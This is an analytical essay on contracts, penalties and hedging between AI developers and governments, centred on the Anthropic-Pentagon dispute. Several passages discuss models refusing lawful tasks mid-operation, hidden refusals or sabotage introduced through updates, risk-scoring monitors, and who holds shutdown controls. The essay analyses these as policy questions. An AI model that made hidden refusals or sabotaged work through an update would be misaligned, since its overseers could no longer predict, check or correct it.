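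Even rare refusals can matter in a long chain of tasks. If a model refuses one request in 1,000 at random, the chance that it refuses at least one step in an operation with 200 automated steps is 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If it refuses one request in 100, the chance is 87%. An officer can repeat the request or do the step by hand, but only if there is time.

### Could Anthropic change a model already in use?

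Anthropic can't access a model that the Pentagon has already deployed, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. The company told the appeals court the same in April, according to Miller and Swift's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (2026). A deployed model doesn't change on its own, although Michael had warned that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

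The government's account of the danger changed within a week. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His declaration of 24 March discussed only the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Judge Lin took the change as a sign that officials had made up their reasons afterwards. Another possibility is that officials learned how the system worked and kept only the concern that still applied.

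Lin thought the risk from updates was not unique to Anthropic, because many suppliers of defence software could put something unwanted in an update. She also pointed to news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April. An agency that expected sabotage would be unlikely to install the same company's newest model, although it might do so for work where a failure would be harmless.

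The appeals court started from the restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude. The majority explained that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains it to follow a "constitution" of written principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. The majority wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". It also relied on the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation, which it said had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

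According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that training could constrain the Pentagon's operations even if Anthropic could not access a model afterwards. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's petition, in which the company says the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, called Anthropic's manipulation of Claude a "certainty", not just a risk.

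The two courts therefore disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin considered whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage a model, and found no reason to think it would. The Washington majority considered whether Anthropic's open choices in training might stop a model from doing what the Pentagon wanted. The majority's reading may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

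Officers can plan around a refusal they know to expect, such as Claude's refusal to help with chemical weapons. They have more reason to worry that the next model will decline something the current one does. Training a model on broad principles makes refusals harder to predict, because the model has to weigh the principles against each other in each new case. At the hearing in May, Katsas set aside the idea of a kill switch and said that the Pentagon still had a concern: "The model is unpredictable." Axios pointed out that this problem isn't unique to Anthropic, so replacing Claude with a rival model doesn't remove it.

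### Where can a limit sit?

A developer can set limits on a model's use in a contract, in the model's training, or in filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. It can also give the government a copy of the model and so give up its power to change that copy. The table shows who controls each arrangement.

| Where the limit or promise sits | Who can change it | Who would notice |
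|---|---|---|
| Contract text | Both sides together, or the government alone if the wording depends on how it reads the law | Both sides would notice an amendment, but only the government would see a forbidden use on a secret network |
| The model's training | The developer, by training a replacement | Government testers, if their tests cover the task; otherwise users, when the model refuses |
| Filters the developer runs | The developer, at any time | Users, if a filter starts blocking their work |
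| A copy the government holds | The government, which decides when to replace it | Only the government |

Contract text is even weaker when the government uses a developer's model through another company, as the Pentagon did when it used Claude in Maven through Palantir. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that a separate commercial agreement between the developer and that company may set the terms of use. The developer may then have no direct claim against the government if an official ignores those terms.

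The Pentagon can test a new model's training, but it needs many tests to rule out rare refusals. To be 95% confident that a model refuses fewer than one in 1,000 typical requests, testers would have to send it about 3,000 of them without a refusal. They would also have to know what typical requests will look like in a future war.

Filters are much easier to change than training, because the developer doesn't have to replace the model. Filters can stop a forbidden use as it happens, which a contract can't do. But a developer that controls the filters can also block a lawful operation. The Pentagon wrongly thought Anthropic had this power over Claude.

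Giving a government a copy is the strongest commitment a developer can make about an existing model, but the copy loses value as better models appear. Suppose it provides 10 units of value in its first month, and each month provides a tenth less than the month before. Over seven months, about as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude, the copy provides 52 units, compared with 70 for a model that the developer keeps up to date. Over two years, it provides 92 units instead of 240. A copy therefore protects a government well against a sudden withdrawal, but poorly against a developer that stops supplying new models.

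The government must also have the right to keep using the copy, or the power to do so without permission. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. If so, Anthropic could hardly have threatened to take the existing model away from the Pentagon.

When a copy of the model runs on a secret network, the developer cannot check whether officials respect its limits, but filters controlled by the developer make the government dependent on its goodwill. The two sides could reduce both problems by letting inspectors with security clearances read records of how officials use the model, but not interrupt that use. The developer would then learn of a breach too late to prevent it, but early enough to raise it before supplying the next model.

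### What did OpenAI agree to?

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon used both contract text and filters. The two sides negotiated it in a few days, and Altman later admitted that it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI has published parts of the agreement but, according to Tillipman, not the full text or the type of contract. Both omissions matter because a supplier with a prototype deal may have only the remedies it negotiated.

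The published terms allow "any lawful use" and tie sensitive uses to existing law and policy on autonomous weapons, surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in domestic law enforcement. OpenAI says the references are to the laws and policies "as they exist today". If that wording works as OpenAI intends, the Pentagon couldn't widen the permitted uses by rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons, but it could still change how it interprets the old text.

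Altman announced amendments on 2 March, three days after the deal. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, and some users had started a boycott. Under the new wording, and consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon must not "intentionally" use the system to carry out domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

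Tillipman doubts that the amendment adds much. She thinks the reference to applicable laws probably leaves the Pentagon to decide what counts as surveillance. The word "intentionally" may also exclude cases where officials learn about Americans as a by-product of another task. If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign company's contacts and the answer includes the movements of 500 Americans, the Pentagon could argue that the ban doesn't apply because the analyst didn't set out to watch them.

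The filters may protect OpenAI's limits better than the wording does. OpenAI says it supplies its models only through the cloud, controls access and monitoring, and has its own cleared staff take part. It also says it can update its filters and check for itself whether the Pentagon is respecting the limits. Nobody outside the arrangement can confirm how this works on secret networks.

In July, OpenAI published national security principles that describe its limits more simply. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for "high-stakes automated decisions". Anthropic never demanded the last of these. The quoted sentence doesn't include the word "intentionally",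 but the principles are OpenAI's summary of its contracts, and the contracts themselves would probably matter more in a dispute.

The table compares these terms with what Anthropic wanted.

| Issue | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI says it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful uses, with limits tied to law and policy |
| Surveillance | A ban on mass surveillance of Americans | A ban on intentional domestic surveillance |
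| Weapons | A ban on lethal autonomous warfare | No use to direct autonomous weapons systems |
| Technical control | None over deployed models | Filters that OpenAI runs and can update |
| Result | Exclusion from Pentagon work | A contract for secret networks |

Tillipman argues that the main difference lies in who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted bans that didn't depend on the Pentagon's interpretation, while OpenAI accepted limits that the Pentagon would largely interpret. She adds that the Pentagon preferred OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk that a supplier would disable a model during an operation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's filters, which, if OpenAI describes them accurately, give it more power to interrupt the Pentagon's work than Anthropic ever had.

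Perhaps the Pentagon cared more about who had the formal final say than about who could technically block a request. Or it may have trusted OpenAI not to use the filters against a lawful operation. Altman told employees in early March that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He also said he hoped good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. On that account, OpenAI can keep its filters only while its models are good enough for the government to tolerate them.

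Hegseth's January memorandum, however, told Pentagon officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military work. Tillipman thinks these constraints include filters and trained refusals as well as contract terms. The published parts of OpenAI's agreement don't settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. For civilian agencies, the General Services Administration has proposed a similar rule that would prohibit AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

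### What did the released contracts add?

In September 2026 The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, on OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Under the 2025 agreements, all four companies were to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The release included one contract for OpenAI's work on secret networks, but the Pentagon had not yet produced the other companies' equivalent contracts.

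One document contained a request for "minimal refusal rates" that OpenAI says it rejected. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives reasons to be careful about that claim. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing in the release was marked "draft". A separate page showed that OpenAI and the government had signed a version with the same number on 6 February. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

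The Pentagon may have released the wrong file, but even if the clause never took effect, the document is good evidence of what officials wanted from a supplier. They asked for a model that would refuse less often, which they could measure, unlike a promise to be a reliable partner. A developer could agree to such a standard for a fixed list of tasks and remain free to refuse others. However, the list would have to be public enough for both sides to enforce, and the Pentagon might not want to list in advance every task it plans to give a model.

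### When does a penalty work?

A penalty for breaking a promise must be larger when breaches are harder to detect, but the risk of false accusations limits how large it can be. Suppose an inspector catches a breach with probability p and wrongly accuses a developer that kept its word with probability q. If breaking the promise would gain the developer G, a penalty F deters it when pF is greater than G. An honest developer will sign only if qF is less than B, where B is what the deal is otherwise worth to it. The penalty must therefore be between G/p and B/q.

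The table applies these conditions to a promise that is easy to check and one that is hard to check. The numbers are invented.

| | Six months' notice before withdrawing a model | No hidden refusals in the next model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of catching a breach (p) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a false accusation (q) | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Gain from breach (G) | 6 | 6 |
| Value of the deal to an honest developer (B) | 4 | 4 |
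| F must be greater than | 6.7 | 30 |
| F must be smaller than | 400 | 26.7 |

Whether a developer gave notice is a yes-or-no question, so an inspector will rarely get it wrong. With a penalty of 10, a developer that withdraws without notice expects to lose 9, more than the 6 it gains. An honest developer expects to lose only 0.1 to false accusations, so it signs.

No penalty can deter hidden refusals without also leading honest developers to turn the contract down. Testers often miss these refusals, so the penalty would have to exceed 30 to deter a breach. But testers may also mistake an ordinary error for sabotage, so a penalty that large would cost an honest developer more than 4.5 on average, and the deal is worth only 4.

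The real position is slightly worse, because a developer that keeps its word also risks a penalty. Honesty only lowers that risk from p to q, so (p − q)F has to exceed G. This barely changes the result for the notice period, but it raises the minimum penalty for hidden refusals from 30 to 120. At that level, an honest developer would lose 18 on average to false accusations.

Better tests help more than bigger penalties here. If testers still caught only one hidden refusal in five but cut false accusations from 15% to 2%, a penalty of 40 would work. A dishonest developer would expect to lose 8 and an honest one 0.8, and the 7.2 difference exceeds the gain from breach. This gives a developer one reason to help the Pentagon understand its models' ordinary mistakes.

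The result also depends on who decides whether a breach has occurred. Suppose the government decides for itself, and developers think it is 50% likely to accuse an honest developer of withdrawing a model without notice. With a penalty of 10, an honest developer expects to lose 5 and won't sign. A developer that has already signed also has less reason to behave well, because honesty reduces its expected penalty by only 4, from 9 to 5, while a breach gains it 6.

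Lin's findings suggest that developers have some reason for this fear. She saw no basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning sabotage, yet the Pentagon had excluded it. The appeals court upheld the other designation, but a developer that openly trains its models to refuse some tasks can't tell from that ruling how to avoid the penalty. A contract that named the refusals the Pentagon had accepted, and had an independent panel judge any others, would help both sides.

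### Promises that no contract enforces

Developers also make promises to the public, which they can usually change without anyone's consent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company plans to apply as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That version took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but the shared date is not evidence that the two were connected.

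Anyone who relied on the old pledge has reason to trust Anthropic's voluntary promises less. In the terms used above, the company set its own F, mainly damage to its reputation, and the gain from breaking the pledge grew as its rivals advanced. Yet Anthropic's record that week was mixed, because two days later it refused to drop its two restrictions, even though the immediate harm to the company was much greater.

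For the Pentagon, the old pledge also threatened its supply, because a developer that pauses development can't deliver its next model on time, and the Pentagon would have had no say in whether to pause. Dropping the pledge made Anthropic a slightly more dependable supplier, but people who wanted it to stop if its models became dangerous could depend on it less. A developer can't give both groups a firm promise unless the contract states what happens during a pause, for example by letting the government keep using the current model.

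Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that they agreed to police themselves, and that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor may raise the chance of catching a breach, but the breach would still carry no legal penalty. The companies would, however, risk embarrassment and perhaps the loss of government work.

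The accord also covers how the companies develop AI, not whether the Pentagon will get the models it has paid for. An auditor could find that a developer follows all its safety procedures, including one that makes its next model refuse more military requests.

A law can attach a penalty to what an auditor finds. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The act wasn't written for military AI, but 6% of Anthropic's $35 billion revenue would be $2.1 billion, about twenty times the most it could have earned in a year from its Pentagon agreement. A penalty of that size could deter a breach even if detection were fairly unlikely.

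OpenAI has said it would accept some legal duties of this kind. Broadband Breakfast reports that, in an October letter to California's governor, the company backed mandatory annual audits by independent bodies and "effective shutdown controls". It has also supported federal testing of advanced models, possibly by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Testing and reporting would make it harder for a developer to change a model without the government noticing.

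Shutdown controls could make the Pentagon's problem worse, depending on who holds them. A law requiring developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model would give them the kill switch that officials feared in March. If whoever runs the model held the switch instead, a commander could stop a misbehaving system, and the developer couldn't shut down a working one. An audit could then check whether the developer had kept hidden access, which is a narrower and more useful question for the Pentagon than whether it trusts the company.

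## When does it pay to hedge instead of relying on a promise?

A party that can't get a dependable promise can hedge by spending money or effort now on an alternative that will limit its loss if the other side lets it down. A government can keep a second supplier able to do the same work, or build its own models. A developer can look for other customers and for political allies.

### The hedging rule

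Suppose a government would lose 100 if its only AI supplier stopped serving it, and a second source costing 14 would cut that loss to 30. The government pays the 14 whether or not the supplier stops, but saves 70 if it does. The hedge is therefore worth buying if the chance of the supplier stopping is above 20% (14/70).

Promises and hedges can partly replace each other. If a contract with a credible penalty lowers the chance of a breakdown from 30% to 10%, the hedge saves only 7 on average, which no longer covers its cost. A government that has already hedged also gains less from the contract, which saves it 6 on average instead of 20.

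The rule compares hedging with doing nothing, but a government can also wait and buy a replacement after a breakdown. Suppose the loss builds up over 20 months, at 5 a month without a replacement and 1.5 a month with one. The table shows when hedging in advance is better than waiting.

| Months needed to get a replacement working | Total cost of a breakdown if the government waited | Hedging in advance pays if the chance of a breakdown is above |
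|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 58 | 50% |
| 7 | 68.5 | 36% |
| 10 | 79 | 29% |
| 20 | 100 | 20% |

The second column includes 14 for the replacement, except in the last row, where a replacement would come too late to be worth buying. The Pentagon says it replaced Claude in about seven months. A government that could count on switching that fast would need to be quite worried about a breakdown before a hedge was worth paying for, but in February the Pentagon didn't know how long the switch would take.

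In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend early spending for a related reason. They want governments to build expertise and testing capacity before they know how they will need to regulate AI, because waiting for certainty may leave too little time to build them. Their argument is about regulators, but it also applies to a defence ministry that needs years to certify a new system.

### How a second source affects the first supplier

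A second source can pay for itself even if the first supplier never leaves. In the Nash split, raising the government's outside option from 10 to 50 increased its share of the deal by 20, more than the 14 that the hedge costs here. The extra 20 comes out of the developer's share, so the government and the developer together are still worse off by the 14 spent on the hedge.

Hedging may also lead the first supplier to invest less. Suppose it can spend 12 on an improvement that adds 30 to the value of the deal. Under the Nash rule it gets half of the 30, so it makes the improvement. A rival changes this only if it can copy part of the improvement. If copying would raise the government's outside option by another 10, the first supplier would gain only 10 from the improvement and wouldn't make it. The government would then have gained 20 in bargaining power, spent 14 on the hedge and lost its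 15 share of the improvement's value, leaving it 9 worse off than with one supplier.

Some suppliers deliberately create a competitor. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini explained why in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988). By licensing a rival to make the same product, a seller gives up the power to raise the price later, so customers have less reason to fear hold-up. Andrea Shepard made a similar argument about quality in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987). A seller can't easily write good service into a contract, but competition between licensees gives customers a reason to expect it.

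An agency stays away if it would have to spend 6 to use a model worth 10 and expects to keep only 5 of the 10. If a licensed rival holds the price at 3, the agency keeps 7 and, after spending 6, makes a profit of 1. If the developer and its licensee split the 3 evenly, the developer earns 1.5 instead of nothing.

In the early 1980s Intel let AMD make its processors, partly because IBM wanted a second source for its personal computers. Intel later refused to share the design of its newer 386 chip. The licence had protected buyers of the older chips, but not those counting on a second source for the 386.

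An AI developer could license its current model to another company in the same way, but the government would still depend on the developer for later models. A licence also would not settle a dispute over usage restrictions unless the licensee could drop them, which Anthropic would be very unlikely to allow. Developers already sell their models through several cloud companies, but this creates competition in hosting, and the developer still controls the model.

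### The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon took a first step towards hedging in July 2025, when it made awards to four developers. But in early 2026 only Anthropic's models were running on its classified systems, and a model that can't yet run on the right network gives little protection. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that when the department learned that "one partner didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted", it found several others. Much of the hedging therefore came after the relationship had started to break down.

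On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on secret and more highly classified networks, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The department said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier.

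Of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements, OpenAI, Google and xAI were the obvious candidates for work that needs a model about as good as Claude. OpenAI's agreement was the one it had already announced. Amazon and Microsoft had long worked on classified systems, and Newsmax says it was unclear how much the new agreements changed. Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models, not its chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released any model by July.

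The Pentagon hasn't said what it is paying, so outsiders can't apply the hedging rule to these agreements. An official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the companies had not yet signed formal contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, asked Hegseth for the full terms in a letter on 6 July, and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies limits it had refused Anthropic.

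Warren also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". She concluded that the Pentagon was using its talks with other suppliers to pressure the company. The department's stated aim was to avoid dependence. Both could be true, because a second supplier insures a buyer and also strengthens its bargaining position.

Alternatives arrived slowly even on GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there only on 31 August. That was six months after the President's order against Anthropic.

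The US health department's experience with Claude shows what can happen without a hedge. The department gave its staff Claude in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer. As that offer neared its end in October 2026, the department said it would buy Claude without a competition because only Claude could continue the existing service. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who took this as an admission of dependence and doubted that only Claude could provide what sounded like fairly general chatbot services. The department's drug regulator had already begun moving its chatbot from Claude to Gemini, so switching was possible for at least some of the work. The department plans to hold a competition among several suppliers later.

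### Can other states insure themselves?

The June export controls gave other countries an example of the kind of loss they were insuring against. Businesses and government users in allied states lost access to two of Anthropic's models "without warning and without any contractual remedy", according to *Sovereign by necessity?*.

Several governments had already started funding their own computing. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI computing. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, and later that year Britain promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. These sums are small compared with Anthropic's cloud computing commitments of about $450 billion.

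The gap is likely to widen. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that the cost of leading models multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. If a state's budget covers a tenth of that cost this year, the same budget would cover a twentieth next year at the lower rate and one thirty-fifth at the higher. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems. The paper therefore argues that most states cannot realistically train models at the leaders' pace. It recommends that they negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with neighbours and run models on hardware they control.

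A state with its own computers but no frontier developer can run an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone may download. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) calls such models an instrument of sovereign control, because no supplier can withdraw a copy the government already holds. It also claims that they have caught up with the best closed models for most tasks.

Official tests of one recent model don't support that claim for cyber operations. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports the results:

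| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off safeguards on the closed models, so a government that bought those models in the ordinary way might get less out of them. The tests are also weak evidence of how the models would perform in routine office work, where an open model may be good enough.

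A government should therefore apply the hedging rule separately to each kind of work. Suppose an open model costs 14. If it cuts the loss from a breakdown from 100 to 30 for summarising documents, it is worth using when the chance of a breakdown is above 20%. If it cuts the loss only to 85 for cyber defence, it is worth using only when that chance is above 93%.

Kimi K3 is also Chinese, so it is an awkward fallback for an American ally and an unlikely one for the Pentagon. Michael has called for an "American alternative" to Chinese open models, which may explain why Nvidia and Reflection were on his list.

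### The right to take your work elsewhere

A customer can also hedge by making sure that whatever it builds around one supplier's system will work with another's. Xie models this for companies that build AI agents on somebody else's platform, in five steps:

1. The platform decides how much of a company's configurations, performance records and permitted data the company may take elsewhere.
2. A rival platform decides how much of that material it will recognise.
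3. The company invests in its agents.
4. The first platform sets its fees, knowing that the company can't undo the investment.
5. The company stays or leaves.

In the basic version, the platform raises its fees until staying is worth no more to the company than leaving, so the company's investment depends on what it could take with it if it left. In Xie's hypothetical numerical example, a company that can take nothing from the platform invests 0.2, because its general code and skills are still useful elsewhere. If it can take everything, it invests 0.7. The platform does best by letting the company take 42%, which leads the company to invest 0.41. Compared with letting it take nothing, the platform has to leave the company a better return but earns fees on about twice as much investment.

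Fixing the fees would also protect the company's investment, but Xie finds that the right to leave is better when future costs are hard to predict. A promise on fees is better when the records would go out of date or reveal too much to rivals.

A government agency can be in the same position as the company in Xie's model. An agency that must spend 6 on a system worth 10 would invest if it could move enough of its work elsewhere to make leaving worth 3, because it would then get 6.5 under the Nash rule. It would invest as long as leaving was worth more than 2. In Xie's basic version, where the supplier can make a final offer, leaving would have to be worth more than 6.

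The right to leave is useless if no other supplier accepts the records. Xie shows that two platforms may each wait for the other to pay for a common system, even though both would gain from it. A record of how often Claude got a task right is little help in judging Grok, but an agency can reuse its test questions, the correct answers and many of its instructions. An agency could ask to own these when it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. That might have made the health department's position easier.

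### How developers hedge

Commercial revenue is Anthropic's main protection against the Pentagon. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Harris and Cho report that during the first months of the dispute, its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May. It also had $131 billion on hand before it listed its shares, according to thezvi.

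Private customers bring other pressures. Harris and Cho note that users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its Pentagon deal.

Anthropic has also kept selling to the rest of the US government. On 27 October it announced an agreement that gives federal, state, local and tribal bodies a 40% discount on usage fees, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic's own figures, which nobody has independently verified, are that about 500 government organisations use Claude and that weekly use of its government version has risen about eightfold since February.

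Federal customers are only a partial hedge, because the President's February order covered their agencies too. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its main purchasing list and restored it only after Judge Lin's injunction in March. Commercial sales aren't fully protected from government action either. The June export controls applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the two models for all customers, including Americans. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again.

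Developers and their leaders also spend on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Much of the money went to two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

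| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million. The network's higher success rate doesn't show that it had more influence, since it backed many candidates in safe seats. In one New York primary, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Bores lost despite $15 million in spending by Public First to support him.

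Political spending can be a reasonable hedge even if it changes the odds only slightly. If a change in the law would be worth 15 to a developer, raising its chance from 25% to 35% is worth 1.5. But if a rival spends enough to bring the chance back to 25%, both will have spent money without changing the odds. The political groups they fund also campaign mainly over AI regulation, so their success might do little for a developer in a dispute over a defence contract.

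### When all the alternatives fail together

A second supplier helps only if it can still deliver when the first fails. If whatever stops the first supplier has an even chance of also stopping the second, the hedge in the opening example saves an average of 35 in a breakdown instead of 70. The chance of a breakdown must then be above 40% for the hedge to be worthwhile.

Adding suppliers doesn't help much if they share an objection. Suppose each of three developers has a 20% chance of refusing a new military use. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8%. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a scandal that would make the use unacceptable to every developer's staff. Each developer's chance of refusing can still be 20%, but the chance that all three refuse is now about 10%, and a fourth supplier would barely lower it.

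Some of the suppliers that replaced Anthropic also have limits. OpenAI's resemble Anthropic's two exceptions, and a source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's agreement requires uses to be consistent with civil liberties and constitutional rights. Hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive that same week to reject all classified work, but Google signed anyway.

It isn't clear whether these limits would make the suppliers refuse anything the Pentagon wants. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. If he was right, the new suppliers are a good hedge against the refusal the Pentagon met in February, but if OpenAI intends to hold to its stated limits, the Pentagon could meet much the same refusal again. Michael told CNBC that the department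 negotiates such limits with each company and that they "have different views". Those differences protect the Pentagon more than the number of suppliers does.

All suppliers can also share technical weaknesses. Harris and Cho cite a December 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "vulnerabilities in every system" it had tested. If the same attack works on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, switching between them won't stop it.

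Governments outside the United States also face a legal risk that is common to all their American suppliers. A European ministry that uses Claude and keeps ChatGPT as a fallback is protected if Anthropic withdraws its model, but the US government could restrict access to both. An open-weight model on the ministry's own computers would keep running, though it would do some of the work less well.

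## What do past contracts and experiments show about which promises hold?

How much a government or developer should spend on hedging depends on how often promises of this kind fail. Governments and frontier AI developers have signed too few contracts with each other to estimate the failure rate. Economists have much better records of older deals in coal, roads, water and oil that raise similar problems, and they have tested promises in laboratories.

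### Coal contracts and tied investment

Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. He found that the two sides signed longer contracts when their investments depended more on each other, as the theory of contract length predicts. The clearest case of such dependence is a power station next to a mine, since each would be worth much less without the other.

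The contract could also explain the plant's location, because a utility that expects a long relationship has more reason to build next to the mine. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem using a 1990 change to the Clean Air Act that led utilities to reconsider their coal purchases for environmental reasons. Kacker compared how contracts changed where the law had more effect and where it had less, and found wide support for the theory.

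*The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin* (Kerkvliet and Shogren, 2001) reports broadly similar results for a single mining region. Contracts there lasted longer when mines had invested more in their reserves and when utilities had built generating units suited to that coal. But partners who had dealt with each other before signed shorter contracts, perhaps because they already knew how the other side behaved and needed less written protection.

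These studies are much better evidence of what careful companies ask for than of whether the other side kept its promises. They also concern companies that could sue each other on equal terms. On this evidence, the two-year awards of July 2025 make sense if adapting a general model for the Pentagon was cheap. A developer asked to build a data centre that only a defence ministry could use would probably want a much longer contract.

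### How often do the two sides reopen a contract?

In an infrastructure concession, a government lets a company build or run something like a road or a water system and keep what users pay. This is closer to the AI case because the company's partner is a state. For *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), Guasch collected nearly 1,000 Latin American contracts awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. According to *Renegotiations* (2014), governments and companies had renegotiated 54.4% of the transport contracts and 74.4% of the water contracts in this set. By the end of 2006, Chile had renegotiated 47 of the 50 concessions that its public works ministry awarded between 1992 and 2005. Renegotiating Mexico's highway contracts cost taxpayers more than $8 billion.

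The parties to the Latin American contracts first renegotiated an average of 2.2 years after the award, although many of the contracts were meant to last for decades. The company asked to renegotiate in 61% of cases, the government in 26%, and both in the rest.

One likely reason is that a company can win a contract with a low bid and ask for more money once it is hard to replace. Suppose a job costs 100. An honest company bids 100, while a rival bids 80 because it expects to get another 30 later. The rival wins, and the government ends up paying 110. Anthropic's $1 deal with US agencies also had a very low opening price. That isn't evidence that the company planned to charge more once agencies depended on it, but an agency should ask what the second year will cost before it accepts such a deal.

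Renegotiation isn't always a broken promise, since costs and needs change. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* examined changes requested by governments in 307 water and transport projects in five countries between 1989 and 2000. It distinguished changes that benefit both sides from changes that only move money from one to the other. Like an earlier study of changes requested by companies, it found that having a regulator in place when the government awarded the concession was important, and that contracts capping the company's prices were fragile.

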